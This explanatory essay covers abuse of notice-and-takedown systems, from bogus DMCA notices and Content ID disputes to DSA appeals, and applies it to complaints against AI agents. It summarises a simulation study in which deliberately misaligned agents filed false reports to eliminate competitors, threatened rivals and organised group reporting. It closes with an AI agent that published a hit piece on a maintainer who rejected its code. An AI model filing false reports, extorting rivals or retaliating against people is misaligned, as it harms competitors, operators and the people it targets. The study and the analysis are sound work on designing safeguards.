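In March 2026 Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism, published an investigation of Clickout Media, a company that buys respected news sites, replaces their journalists with AI-generated writers and fills the pages with links to offshore gambling. Within days Google removed the article from its search results. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes the copyright notice behind the removal. The sender, using the name "US Hub", claimed that Press Gazette had copied an article in The Verge, but that article was about Google's crackdown on manipulation of its search results. A follow-up story by Search Engine Land also disappeared from the results. Google had restored both by 31 March, according to PPC Land's *Google reinstates articles exposing Clickout Media after bogus DMCA takedowns*. Nobody has identified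 the sender.

In June a second Press Gazette story about Clickout disappeared from Google search. Ponsford (2026) reports in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* that the sender, "DRF Corp", named a Reddit post about casinos as the original. Both senders accused Press Gazette of "copying our entire content word for word, including all images", so they were probably the same person or used the same template. Waugh (2026) reports in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* that someone has filed more than 10,000 requests under DRF's name.

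Anyone who compared the two pages would have seen that both claims were false. A false complaint about an agent's conduct would be harder to expose, because there is no original to compare it with.

Repeated wording can also expose false notices. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes a search of the Lumen archive for an odd phrase from one suspicious notice, which found 180 notices with identical text from invented companies with "Media Corporation" in their names. This method depends on senders reusing their text, and a language model can write every notice differently.

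Press Gazette got its articles back within days, but only because search specialists noticed they were missing. Waugh says Google did not notify the publication in either case. Helsinki Times (2026) says false notices kept its own articles out of Google's results for months. An operator would probably notice a stopped agent sooner than a publisher would notice a missing search result, because the agent's work stops.

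### Removing competitors

Google (2023) sued two men in Vietnam over the largest documented scheme. The men appeared to be connected with websites selling printed T-shirts. Google accused them of creating at least 65 accounts and using them to file false reports against more than 117,000 web addresses, mostly belonging to rival shops. It suspected that their reports against another half a million addresses were also false.

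The senders used fake names throughout and often claimed to represent famous people or companies. In one notice they posed as Elon Musk's representatives and complained about a T-shirt with the words "Pharmacy Technician". Google's form required them to swear that they had authority to act, but this evidently did not deter them. In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), a federal court in California gave Google a default judgment because the defendants never appeared, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

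Each account reported 1,800 addresses on average, so a limit on reports per account would have slowed the scheme. But under ClawHub's early rule, which hid an agent add-on after four reports and allowed each user 20 active reports, 65 accounts could still have kept 325 add-ons hidden at a time.

A business that sells subscriptions has a similar reason to report a rival's retention agent. If the platform suspends the agent for two weeks, the rival loses customers, and some of them may go to the business that complained.

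### Extortion and coordinated harassment

A false report can also serve as a threat. In *YouTube v. Brady*, filed in Nebraska in 2019, YouTube accused a man of filing false copyright notices against people who made Minecraft videos. He filed two rounds against one of them and then demanded money not to file a third. YouTube closes channels that collect three copyright strikes, so a third round could have shut the channel down. He settled that autumn, paying $25,000 and apologising.

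An extortionist can demand more when stopping the agent would cost its operator more. In the earlier example of an innocent agent, a 48-hour pause cost the operator $960 and permanent removal cost $20,000. An operator who was sure a false report would succeed might pay up to those amounts to prevent it. Limiting the first response to a short pause would make extortion less profitable and also reduce the harm from honest mistakes.

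Groups also use reporting tools to harass people. In December 2021 Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that targeted activists and other critics of the government. Its members filed hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against their targets. Some set up fake accounts that copied a target, then reported the real account as the impostor. An agent would be vulnerable to the same trick, since anyone can set up an agent with a similar name and the same greeting.

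### Reports for hire

A person who wants something removed can pay someone else to do it. In *‘I terminated this channel’*, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, traced a copyright attack on the news outlet Monitori to a seller who said he worked from India. His "agency" charged $3,000 to $5,000 to get a channel terminated, and clients found it through referrals. He said he did not know who had ordered the attack because the order had come through another vendor.

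Other takedown services advertise more openly, and Waugh found some on freelance work portals. Tax Policy Associates describes the Spanish company Eliminalia, which sold removals on a large scale. It copied articles, backdated the copies, and claimed they were the originals.

Hiring someone to file a report hides the client's motive. A platform could sensibly be more suspicious of a complaint from a target's direct competitor, but the complaint might come from a freelancer with no visible connection to either company. The price also limits who becomes a target. A client needs a strong reason to spend $3,000 or more to get a channel removed, which protects most small businesses.

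### A claim that nobody seems to have checked

Some false claims may have no hostile motive. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) describes the case of Samantha Shokin, who recorded a 50-second version of the public-domain Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic. Her video of it, which had about 125,000 views on YouTube, disappeared in October 2026 because a company called Media Nov Records had claimed the copyright.

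Media Nov runs 500 YouTube channels. The ones 404 Media examined had AI-generated images and repetitive electronic music. The company also advertises automated takedown requests and AI that recognises its clients' music. Its website gives 1996 as its founding date, but according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), the Irish company register lists October 2025.

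YouTube rejected two replies from Shokin. After 404 Media contacted Media Nov, the company asked Shokin for proof of ownership, then withdrew the claim minutes later, saying the video had received no views. The video returned about a day later, according to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026). Media Nov never said which work in its catalogue had prompted the claim.

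Media Nov may have made an honest mistake. The company Loopmasters had sold Shokin's recording in a pack of samples, and dozens of electronic tracks use her voice. If Media Nov's catalogue included one of those tracks, its software could have correctly matched the track to Shokin's recording without detecting which came first.

Earlier in 2026, someone used the distributor Vydia's access to Content ID, YouTube's matching system, to file false copyright claims against videos by the folk singer Murphy Campbell. According to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026), Vydia released them, banned the user and said that AI had played no part in the claims.

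### An experiment with agents that could report each other

People were behind every one of those false reports, at least by setting up the software. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether AI agents would abuse a reporting system without anyone telling them to. They built three simulated environments in which agents competed for 15 rounds:

- **Social.** Each of 16 to 64 agents advertises a product and writes one post a round. Sixty-four simulated users each vote for a favourite post, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, ban deceptive claims, among other things.
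- **Chatbot.** The same numbers of agents compete in pairs, with both agents in a pair answering the same request. Five simulated users vote, and the agent with more votes gets one point. The rules come from OpenAI's policies and ban harmful or inaccurate answers.
- **Fishing.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake with 3,000 fish and can each catch up to 100 a round. The fish reproduce, but if the population falls below 100, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more. The rules, based on a United Nations code, require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

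Every agent's prompt contained the rules and an instruction to report violations. An agent could report any number of others in a round, with a reason for each. Under the simplest enforcement rule, a single report removed its target, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run. Agents could see who had been removed but not who had reported them.

Half of the agents in each run were good and half were bad. The bad agents used Qwen3-Next, an open model with 80 billion parameters, after the researchers had trained it further on bad advice and insecure code. The good agents used the same model after the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. Neither training set involved reporting or competition, but earlier research had found that narrow training on bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment.

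The bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones in all three environments, although they were prompted to follow the rules. In the social and chatbot environments, they also filed a much larger share of false reports. The simplest enforcement rule then removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators.

Some bad agents wrote down their motives for reporting, and one reported a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". No other agents reasoned about reports this explicitly. A few bad agents used private messages to threaten rivals or to ask others to report a third agent, and some fishing agents used the threat of a report as leverage. The bad agents occasionally used the same kinds of extortion and group attack as people have.

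The pattern held for a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. It also got stronger when the researchers doubled the training examples from 10,000 to 20,000, with good agents filing more accurate reports and bad agents filing more false ones. The number of competitors made no clear difference.

In early trials, chatbot agents rarely reported anyone, so Ye and Steinhardt added a sentence to every agent's instructions asking it to think about improving its place on the leaderboard and about whether its last opponent had broken a rule worth reporting. The good agents got the same hint and filed fewer false reports, but the hint mentioned winning and reporting together, which weakens the chatbot result. The social agents' result is more convincing because they abused reporting without that hint.

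### Why the fishing agents told the truth

In the fishing environment, the same bad models reported mostly accurately. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. A marketing agent benefits from the removal of any competitor, because honest and dishonest posts compete for the same 64 votes. In the lake, an agent that catches too much depletes the stock that all the others depend on, including the bad ones. The lake can replace at most 225 fish a round, so three agents that each caught the maximum of 100 would eventually exhaust it. A selfish agent therefore has a reason to report the greedy ones in particular.

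A random accusation is also more often true where more agents break the rules, which may contribute to the difference. A stronger model that judged samples of the transcripts found at least one violation by 70% of fishing agents, compared with 38% of social agents. But the chatbot figure was 62%, and false reports were common there, so this is probably only part of the explanation. Fishing agents could also see every other agent's catch, while social agents saw only the most popular posts.

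The researchers also created bad agents by prompting the model to win at all costs and ignore ethical constraints. These agents filed far more false reports than the specially trained ones in the fishing simulation, which collapsed within three rounds because most agents were gone.

If the incentive explanation is right, the reliability of a complaint about a real agent depends heavily on who makes it. The woman who received fourteen messages from the retention agent is like a fisher who sees the stock falling, because she benefits if the harassment stops and gains nothing from reporting an agent that behaves. A rival's agent on the same marketplace is like a marketing agent, because it gains from any removal. Hotlines that invite agents to report one another could receive both kinds of complaint.

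### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five enforcement mechanisms. All of them relied on voluntary reports and punished violators by removing them, but they treated the evidence differently:

- **Naive** removes every agent that anyone reports.
- **Checked** asks a small language model, the *verifier*, to read the target's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. It removes the target if the verifier finds a clear violation. A false reporter loses nothing and can try again next round.
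- **Backfire** works like Checked, but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
- **RepVote** gives each reporter a reputation that rises with valid reports and falls with invalid ones. Only reports with enough reputation behind them lead to a check.
- **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but each additional false report costs the reporter more than the one before.

For RepVote, let $v$ be the number of an agent's reports that the verifier has confirmed and $f$ the number it has rejected. The agent's reputation is

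$$\rho = \frac{\alpha + v}{\alpha + \beta + v + f}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When it reports someone, the system adds its reputation to the target's suspicion score. The verifier examines the target once this score reaches 2/3, so a single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. After the check, the system updates the reputation of every agent whose report contributed to the score, then resets the score.

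A patient liar can exploit this. Under RepVote an agent can keep a reputation of 2/3 by filing two valid reports for each false one, indefinitely. EscRepVote prevents this by making the first false report count as $k$, the second as $2k$, the third as $3k$ and so on:

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha + v}{\alpha + \beta + v + k\,f(f+1)/2}.$$

Take $k = 3$, the value Ye and Steinhardt used, and an agent with two valid and two false reports. Under RepVote its reputation is

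$$\frac{2+2}{2+1+2+2} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.57.$$

Under EscRepVote the two false reports count as 3 and 6, so its reputation is

$$\frac{2+2}{2+1+2+9} = \frac{4}{14} \approx 0.29.$$

Neither figure reaches 2/3, so this agent can no longer trigger a check alone. Two such agents could trigger one together under RepVote, but it would take three under EscRepVote.

The gap between RepVote and EscRepVote widens as an agent files more reports. An agent that has filed ten false reports needs 20 valid ones to keep a reputation of at least 2/3 under RepVote, and 330 under EscRepVote. An agent that files 300 reports can keep that reputation with 100 false ones under RepVote but only nine under EscRepVote.

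### How well the five mechanisms worked

The researchers scored each mechanism by comparing how quickly it removed violators with how quickly it removed compliant agents. A score of 1 means it did no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. These are the results with the specially trained bad agents, averaged over eight runs:

| Mechanism | Social | Chatbot | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
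| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Backfire's chatbot score is worse than random because the mechanism punishes honest reporters for their own mistakes and for the verifier's. If a good agent reports a rival for a harmful answer and the verifier, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, fails to detect the harm, Backfire removes the good agent and leaves the violator in place. An agent that never reports avoids this risk, so an agent that learned from experience would probably stop reporting.

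Backfire did best against agents whose prompts explicitly told them to weaponize reports. It scored 6.83 in the chatbot environment, compared with 1.83 for EscRepVote, because those agents filed so many false reports that they were soon removed. Ye and Steinhardt still recommend EscRepVote to a designer who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, and in 8 of them it needed less computing for verification than Checked.

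Smaller differences in the scores may be due to chance. In a side experiment with four runs, EscRepVote scored 3.40 in the social environment, but it scored 2.76 with the same settings in the main experiment. That 0.64 gap is larger than EscRepVote's lead over RepVote there.

EscRepVote's escalating penalty also disadvantages honest people who report often, because the formula never erases past errors. This would hardly show in 15 rounds. Suppose an honest reporter is wrong one time in 20, about the share of plain errors in the 2013 sample of copyright notices. After 100 reports, the reporter has 95 valid ones and needs 90 to stay at 2/3. After 120 reports, the reporter has 114 and needs 126. A consumer group that regularly reported agents would therefore lose the ability to trigger a check alone, despite being right 95% of the time, while someone who filed ten correct reports and stopped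 would keep it.

### What the experiment can and cannot predict

Ye and Steinhardt's environments are simulations in which each agent is either good or bad, whereas real agents vary by degree and by task. Half of the simulated agents are bad, which is probably a far larger share than a real platform would face. Under Naive, a small minority could still do a lot of damage. If one bad agent among 64 filed one false report a round, it would remove 15 of the 63 good agents (24%) by the end of the run, provided nobody reported it first.

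Language models also judged who had broken the rules. The main judge agreed with a stronger model on 81% to 89% of agents, but it missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the stronger model found. Some reports counted as false may therefore have been true. The experiment also did not test attacks on the verifier. The verifier reads the reporter's reason, so a dishonest agent could try to write one that manipulates the verifier.

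The biggest uncertainty is how often real agents would resemble the bad ones, which the researchers made deliberately. The good agents came from the same model and mostly reported honestly. But a developer could produce a flawed model by accident. Ye and Steinhardt cite earlier work in which a model learned to cheat on its training tasks and then misbehaved more widely, though its training included no deliberately bad examples.

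The human cases show that people file false reports when they stand to gain. The experiment suggests that an AI agent may file them even if its operator doesn't intend it to. A firm could tell a marketing agent to win attention and follow the platform's rules, and the agent could start reporting the firm's competitors. The firm might not find out until the platform asked about the reports. A penalty only for knowingly false reports would work poorly here, because no person at the firm would have known the reports were false.

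### When a report costs a cent

Automation also changes how many false reports are worth filing. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026), from the owner of WordPress.com, describes bad actors increasingly using AI to exploit notice systems such as the DMCA's. Filing a false report pays whenever

$$q \times G > c,$$

where $q$ is the chance that it succeeds, $G$ is the gain to the sender if it does, and $c$ is the cost of filing.

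Suppose that getting a rival's agent suspended is worth $50. If a person spends $5 worth of time on each report, false reports are profitable only when more than 10% succeed. If an agent can write and submit one for a cent, they are profitable when more than 0.02% succeed. If a platform rejected 999 of every 1,000 false reports, the sender would still get back an average of 5 cents for each cent spent. Accurate review would protect most targets, but it would not deter the sender unless rejected reports also led to a penalty, such as a loss of reputation or of the right to file more.

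Cheaper false reports would also put smaller targets at risk. The agency that attacked Monitori charged thousands of dollars for one channel, but an automated sender could afford to report every small shop in its market.

False reports may do harm even if they never convince a reviewer. In the earlier example, 40 reviewers could decide 240 complaints about agents a day, at an hour each. Someone could file false reports against 2,400 agents for $24, and the reviewers would reach only a tenth of them that day. If reported agents stay paused until someone reviews them, the other 2,160 would remain paused despite having done nothing wrong, and real victims' complaints would be delayed too.

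A limit of 20 active reports per user, like ClawHub's, would force this sender to use 120 accounts. The T-shirt scheme used at least 65, so the limit would make the attack harder but not impossible. Reputation systems are also vulnerable to the use of many accounts. Agents in the simulation could not rejoin under new names, but on a real platform each new account would start at 2/3 and could trigger one check on its own.

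A platform could give new accounts a lower starting reputation. At 1/3, two new accounts would have to report the same agent before the verifier looked at it. This would barely hinder a sender with 120 accounts, but the woman with the fourteen messages has only one account and has probably never reported an agent before, so nobody would check her complaint until another customer complained too.

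## Do appeals and penalties correct the errors?

Appeals and penalties for lying correct wrongful removals only if the wronged people use them, someone reviews the evidence, and the decision comes in time to matter. Defenders of notice systems usually cite these remedies in response to complaints about over-removal. Almost all such systems formally provide both, although the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no counter-notice.

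### YouTube's disputes in 2025

In over 90% of Content ID claims in 2025, the rights holder left the video up and took its advertising revenue. If the uploader disputes a claim, the claimant has 30 days to release it, uphold it or file a formal removal request. An uploader who loses the dispute can appeal, and if neither side gives way, YouTube reinstates the video and the claimant has to go to court. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the figures for each stage, and the 2024 dispute rate comes from TorrentFreak's report from a year earlier.

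| Stage | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2.2 billion | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 0.54% of automated claims | 12,840,608, or 0.51% |
| Disputes that ended in the uploader's favour | 70% | 67.42% |
| Later appeals that uploaders won | – | 75% |
| Claims that reached the last stage | – | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits from that stage | – | Under 1%, so at most 106 |

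Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025, but many of those wins involved no decision about who was right. YouTube also counts a dispute as won when the claimant does not respond within 30 days (*Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, 2021). A record label with thousands of claims may not bother to defend one that earns a few cents.

The same doubt applies to the last stage, where more than 10,500 uploaders kept disputing a claim and the claimant did not sue. Some of those claims were surely wrong, but a lawsuit costs far more than most videos earn, so a claimant with a good case would often not sue either.

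### Why few disputes do not mean few errors

Since its first copyright report in 2021, YouTube has pointed to its low dispute rate. The digital-rights group EFF answered that users don't have the time or money to lobby for improvements and have nowhere else to go.

Systems with very different error rates can have the same dispute rate. Suppose two systems each make a million claims. In one, 5,000 claims are wrong and every wronged uploader disputes the claim. In the other, 100,000 are wrong and one wronged uploader in 20 does. Both would have a dispute rate of 0.5%.

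Uploaders have reasons to let a wrong Content ID claim stand. Many videos earn nothing, so losing the revenue costs the uploader nothing. If the uploader disputes the claim, the claimant can respond with a formal removal request, which can bring the channel a copyright strike. In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's public web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. Uploaders have more reason to contest a removal because it takes down the whole video. But the web form also attracts more false claims, so the gap could reflect either more errors or a greater willingness to dispute them.

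Successful disputes do set a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, show that a platform's own reversals give a lower bound on its wrongful removals, whoever chooses to appeal. If $R$ is the number of reversals, $F$ the number of wrongful removals and $\varepsilon$ the share of reversals that did not really concede an error, then

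$$F \ge (1-\varepsilon)R.$$

The same reasoning applies to Content ID claims. If the claim was wrong in every dispute that uploaders won in 2025, at least 0.35% of claims were wrong. If uploaders won half of those disputes only because claimants let the claims lapse, the minimum is about 0.17%. The dispute records don't set an upper limit on the error rate.

An outside check of randomly chosen claims, including undisputed ones, would measure accuracy directly. So would uploading music whose copyright status is already known. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this in *Out of Tune?* with several thousand private videos on YouTube, and they attribute the problems more to the arrangements around the matching technology than to the technology itself. To measure how much people are discouraged from complaining, a researcher could make complaining easier or less risky and see whether people complain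 more.

### An experiment with the price of complaining

Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, ran an experiment with 148 students at Tilburg University. One student in each pair stood in for a provider such as YouTube, and the other for a creator who posts content. The provider had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution, and half of the mazes did. "Yes" stood for taking the content down and "no" for leaving it up. The creator had 30 seconds to study the same maze. The students' instructions did not mention platforms or copyright.

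Both players started each round with 10 tokens, and the payoffs copied the incentives in a takedown system:

- Any takedown cost the creator 4 tokens.
- Each maze that the provider wrongly left up added 10 percentage points to the chance of losing all the earnings from a set of five rounds.
- A wrongful takedown cost the provider nothing unless the creator objected.
- The creator could object for 2 tokens, but the objection had only a 25% chance of reaching the provider. It then cost the provider 1 token, unless the provider reversed the decision.

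About 50 tokens were at stake in each set, and a provider lost about 5 on average for wrongly leaving a maze up. A provider with no idea of the answer would expect to lose 2.5 tokens by leaving the maze up and at most 0.25 by taking it down. The creator had little reason to object, because objecting cost 2 tokens and gave at most a one-in-four chance of recovering 4.

The students learned to act accordingly. In the first 15 rounds, providers got 28% of the mazes wrong, and 59% of those errors were wrongful takedowns. In the last 15, they got 42% wrong, and 72% of those errors were wrongful takedowns. Creators objected to 20% of takedowns at first and 12% later.

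About half of the students played the later rounds with an outside dispute body. A creator whose objection had failed could pay 5 tokens to take the case to it. If the creator won, the body reversed the takedown and the creator received 8 tokens. Winning was worth 12 tokens in all, and pursuing a case to the end took an outlay of 7, so it was worthwhile for creators who were more than about 58% sure of being right. Under this design, the losing provider bears the fees.

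| Last 15 rounds | Without the dispute body | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Takedowns that creators contested | 12% | 44% |
| Wrongful takedowns, as a share of all first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Mazes wrongly left up, as a share of all first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Provider's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

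Creators contested far more takedowns even though fewer takedowns were wrong, so discouragement explains much of why they had contested so few before. This is the experiment's most useful result for interpreting YouTube's figures.

The improvement in final outcomes is less convincing because it came mainly from the dispute body, which the researchers had programmed never to make a mistake and which providers had to obey. Providers' first decisions improved clearly only on easy mazes, from 61% to 74% correct, and stayed at about 55% on hard ones. Higher penalties for wrong decisions can't make reviewers better at cases that are too hard to judge in the time available.

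The game also had no one to represent the victims of harmful content. Creators almost never objected when a provider left a maze up, so most of the remaining errors were probably mazes wrongly left up. With agents, such errors would include a provider wrongly rejecting the complaint of the woman who received fourteen messages.

### Appeals in the European Union

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to accept free complaints about their decisions for at least six months, both from the person whose content or account they restricted and from the person who sent the notice. Platforms may not decide these complaints by software alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. A user who loses owes the platform nothing if they acted in good faith. The European Commission's original proposal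 would have made these bodies' decisions binding, but the final law does not.

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions in two years through platforms' internal systems, the first stage of appeal, and platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, which gave outcomes for 45.3 million complaints. Platforms had reversed 39.1% of the decisions in those complaints, in full or in part.

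The reversal rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but gave no outcomes for them. The platforms compile these figures themselves, and Trujillo and colleagues found serious inconsistencies in social media companies' reports for the same half-year, so the average is only a rough guide. It does show that second reviews reverse many decisions when complaining is free and easy.

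Users took only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in that half-year, about one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms had rejected. Maynard reports that 85.5% of the decided cases went against the platform, but the platforms had not necessarily misjudged all of those cases.

Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body that reviews platforms' content decisions, issued about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Of these, 88% favoured the user. However, 72% of all decisions were default decisions, which the centre can make when a platform does not hand over the disputed content within 30 days. When its staff did see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, overturning 52% of decisions to remove content and 63% of decisions to leave it up. Users choose which cases to bring, so these rates don't apply to ordinary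 decisions, but they do show that outside reviewers find errors both in removals and in decisions to leave content up.

The appeals process worked worst for account suspensions, which are the closest match to stopping an agent. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but got the relevant content in fewer than 150. It had asked platforms for the last post that led to each suspension, but some said they could not find it and some sent only the profile's short biography. The centre overturned 35% of the few suspensions it could review.

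The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and platforms don't have to comply with its decisions. It had made more than 1,000 decisions in cases brought by three civil society groups, but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Fiala and Husovec's dispute body worked because it always knew the right answer and the provider always complied.

### Punishing false notices

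The leading case on section 512(f), the US penalty for knowingly false copyright notices, began in 2007, when Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second home video of her toddler dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal, which administered the song, had YouTube remove the video. Lenz sent counter-notices, got the video back after about six weeks, and sued Universal.

In *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that senders must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. But the sender needs only a sincere belief that the use is unauthorised, even if a court would disagree. Lenz could recover nominal damages without proving a financial loss. In 2016 the court removed a favourable passage about using algorithms to screen for fair use, so how far a sender can rely on software remains unsettled. The parties settled in 2018, eleven years after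 the takedown.

Few wronged uploaders would spend eleven years on a case like this. YouTube and Google, which could afford to sue, brought the suits described earlier against the Minecraft extortionist and the T-shirt sellers. Similar protection for operators would also have to deal with complainants' honest mistakes. The woman with the fourteen messages, for example, cannot see the agent's instructions and may be sincerely wrong about why it wrote to her.

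Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit unfounded notices or complaints, and then to suspend processing of their submissions if they continue. Anthropic's similar rule covers only notices and doesn't make suspension mandatory. According to Maynard, the largest platforms imposed 438 Article 23 suspensions for notices and 1,654,304 for complaints in the second half of 2025. YouTube accounted for 1,516,915 of the complaint suspensions, but the other platforms still imposed more than 300 times as many for complaints as for notices.

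A rule intended to restrain abuse on both sides is thus applied almost entirely to people contesting a decision, probably because they usually complain from a known account, while a false reporter can use a new name each time. YouTube may also count differently from other platforms. The platform decides whether an objection to its own decision is unfounded, so a user who contests several wrongful removals risks being penalized for it.

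A penalty changes the calculation for a false reporter. Without one, a false report pays when its expected gain, $q \times G$, exceeds the cost of filing, $c$. With a chance $s$ of a penalty of size $P$, the condition becomes

$$q \times G > c + s \times P.$$

In the earlier example, stopping a rival's agent was worth $50, one false report in 1,000 succeeded, and each report cost a cent, so a false report returned 5 cents on average. A $25,000 judgment that follows one false report in a million adds an average of 2.5 cents to the cost of each, so lying is still profitable. A $5 charge on one false report in a hundred adds 5 cents, which makes lying lose money. Small, frequent penalties can deter automated reports better than rare lawsuits. They also punish honest people whose reports the reviewer wrongly rejects, as the Backfire rule did in Ye and Steinhardt's simulation.

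### What AI companies publish about bans

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. The latest figures are in the July 2026 update of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from Anthropic's January 2026 update and *Platform Security* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

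| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of successful appeals tripled. Anthropic may have banned people more broadly, including more innocent ones, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. Some reversals in early 2026 probably concern bans from 2025, but there were too few of those to explain much of the increase.

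The 42,000 reversals imply, by the reasoning of Agarwal and colleagues, that at least about 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans were wrong. If bans that were not appealed were wrong as often as those that were, the total would be about 1.2 million wrong bans. That is probably too high, because a spammer with a thousand accounts has little reason to appeal and would lose. But some innocent people will have opened a new account or moved to a competitor instead of appealing, and the figures don't show how many.

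The counts don't separate out bans that began with an outside complaint or show how many of the banned accounts ran agents. Anthropic says its enforcement relies on its own detection and monitoring. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives counts of government data requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 and links to the company's yearly DSA reports.

### Appealing when an agent is stopped

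The operator is the obvious person to appeal, but stopping an agent also hurts people who have no account with whoever stopped it. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a banned user must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. If Anthropic cut off the subscription business, a customer waiting for the retention agent to finish a refund could not appeal, though the business could.

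The gap is wider when many operators share an account, like the 200 businesses in the earlier example that ran one vendor's template. Only the vendor could appeal, and the 199 blameless businesses would depend on how quickly and how well it appealed. Allowing appeals from anyone who can show they relied on the agent would fix this, but it would add work for reviewers, and some appeals would come from the operator's friends.

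The evidence, like the people affected, is scattered. The operator has the agent's instructions and, if its software kept them, records of what the agent did. It may not know which conversation led to the agent being stopped. It can also choose which records to show, and ten polite conversations are not evidence about the fourteen messages. The model provider can check the operator's account only while it still has its own logs. If it deleted them after 30 days, they would be gone before the average case at Appeals Centre Europe ended.

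A rule could require the provider to restore an agent if it doesn't produce evidence in time, much as the centre's default decisions favour the user. This would give providers a reason to keep and share records, but it would also restore harmful agents whenever another company held the evidence.

Even an operator who wins loses money while waiting. At the $20 an hour used earlier for an innocent agent, the cost of a stop grows like this:

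| Time until the agent is restored | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|
| One week | $3,360 |
| Two weeks, about the shortest wait under section 512's counter-notice rule | $6,720 |
| 30 days, the time a Content ID claimant has to answer a dispute | $14,400 |
| 65 days, the average at Appeals Centre Europe | $31,200 |

In the same example, permanent removal would cost the operator $20,000, and a suspension would cost as much after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. An operator facing a 65-day appeal would do better to rebuild the agent elsewhere, so the right to appeal would be worth almost nothing. *Why there is no due process online* (2019) makes the same complaint about online speech, which is restored too late even when the speaker wins.

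A stop also harms customers. If 250 of the retention agent's 5,000 customers needed an answer during a one-week stop and each lost $10 worth of time or money, they would lose another $2,500 in total, which a successful appeal by the operator would not return.

Charging the provider for wrongful stops, as Fiala and Husovec's dispute body did for takedowns, would make it account for some of these losses. The invented platform described earlier loses $10,000 by ignoring a valid complaint and $100 by wrongly suspending an agent, so it obeys any complaint with more than a 1% chance of being valid. Suppose it must also pay $2,000 whenever an operator wins an appeal. If 60% of wrongly stopped operators appealed and won, roughly the rate in the experiment, the average cost of a wrongful stop would rise to $1,300, and the threshold for obeying a complaint would rise to about 12%. If only 3.5% did,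 about the rate at which people appeal Anthropic's bans, the threshold would be less than 2%.

A much higher fee would make up for the appeals that people don't file, but Fiala and Husovec warn that a provider too afraid of the dispute body could start leaving up content it should remove. An agent provider under the same pressure would reject more valid complaints.

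## Can a report reach someone able to stop the agent?

Many complaints about agents may never reach a decision that could be appealed. A copyright notice names a web address, which identifies a host that can remove the file. A complaint about an agent often has no such address, because the victim sees the conduct, the model provider holds the logs, and the operator controls the software but may not be watching it.

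### An attack by an agent with no known operator

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected an AI agent's code contribution because the project wanted a human to be responsible for such contributions. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

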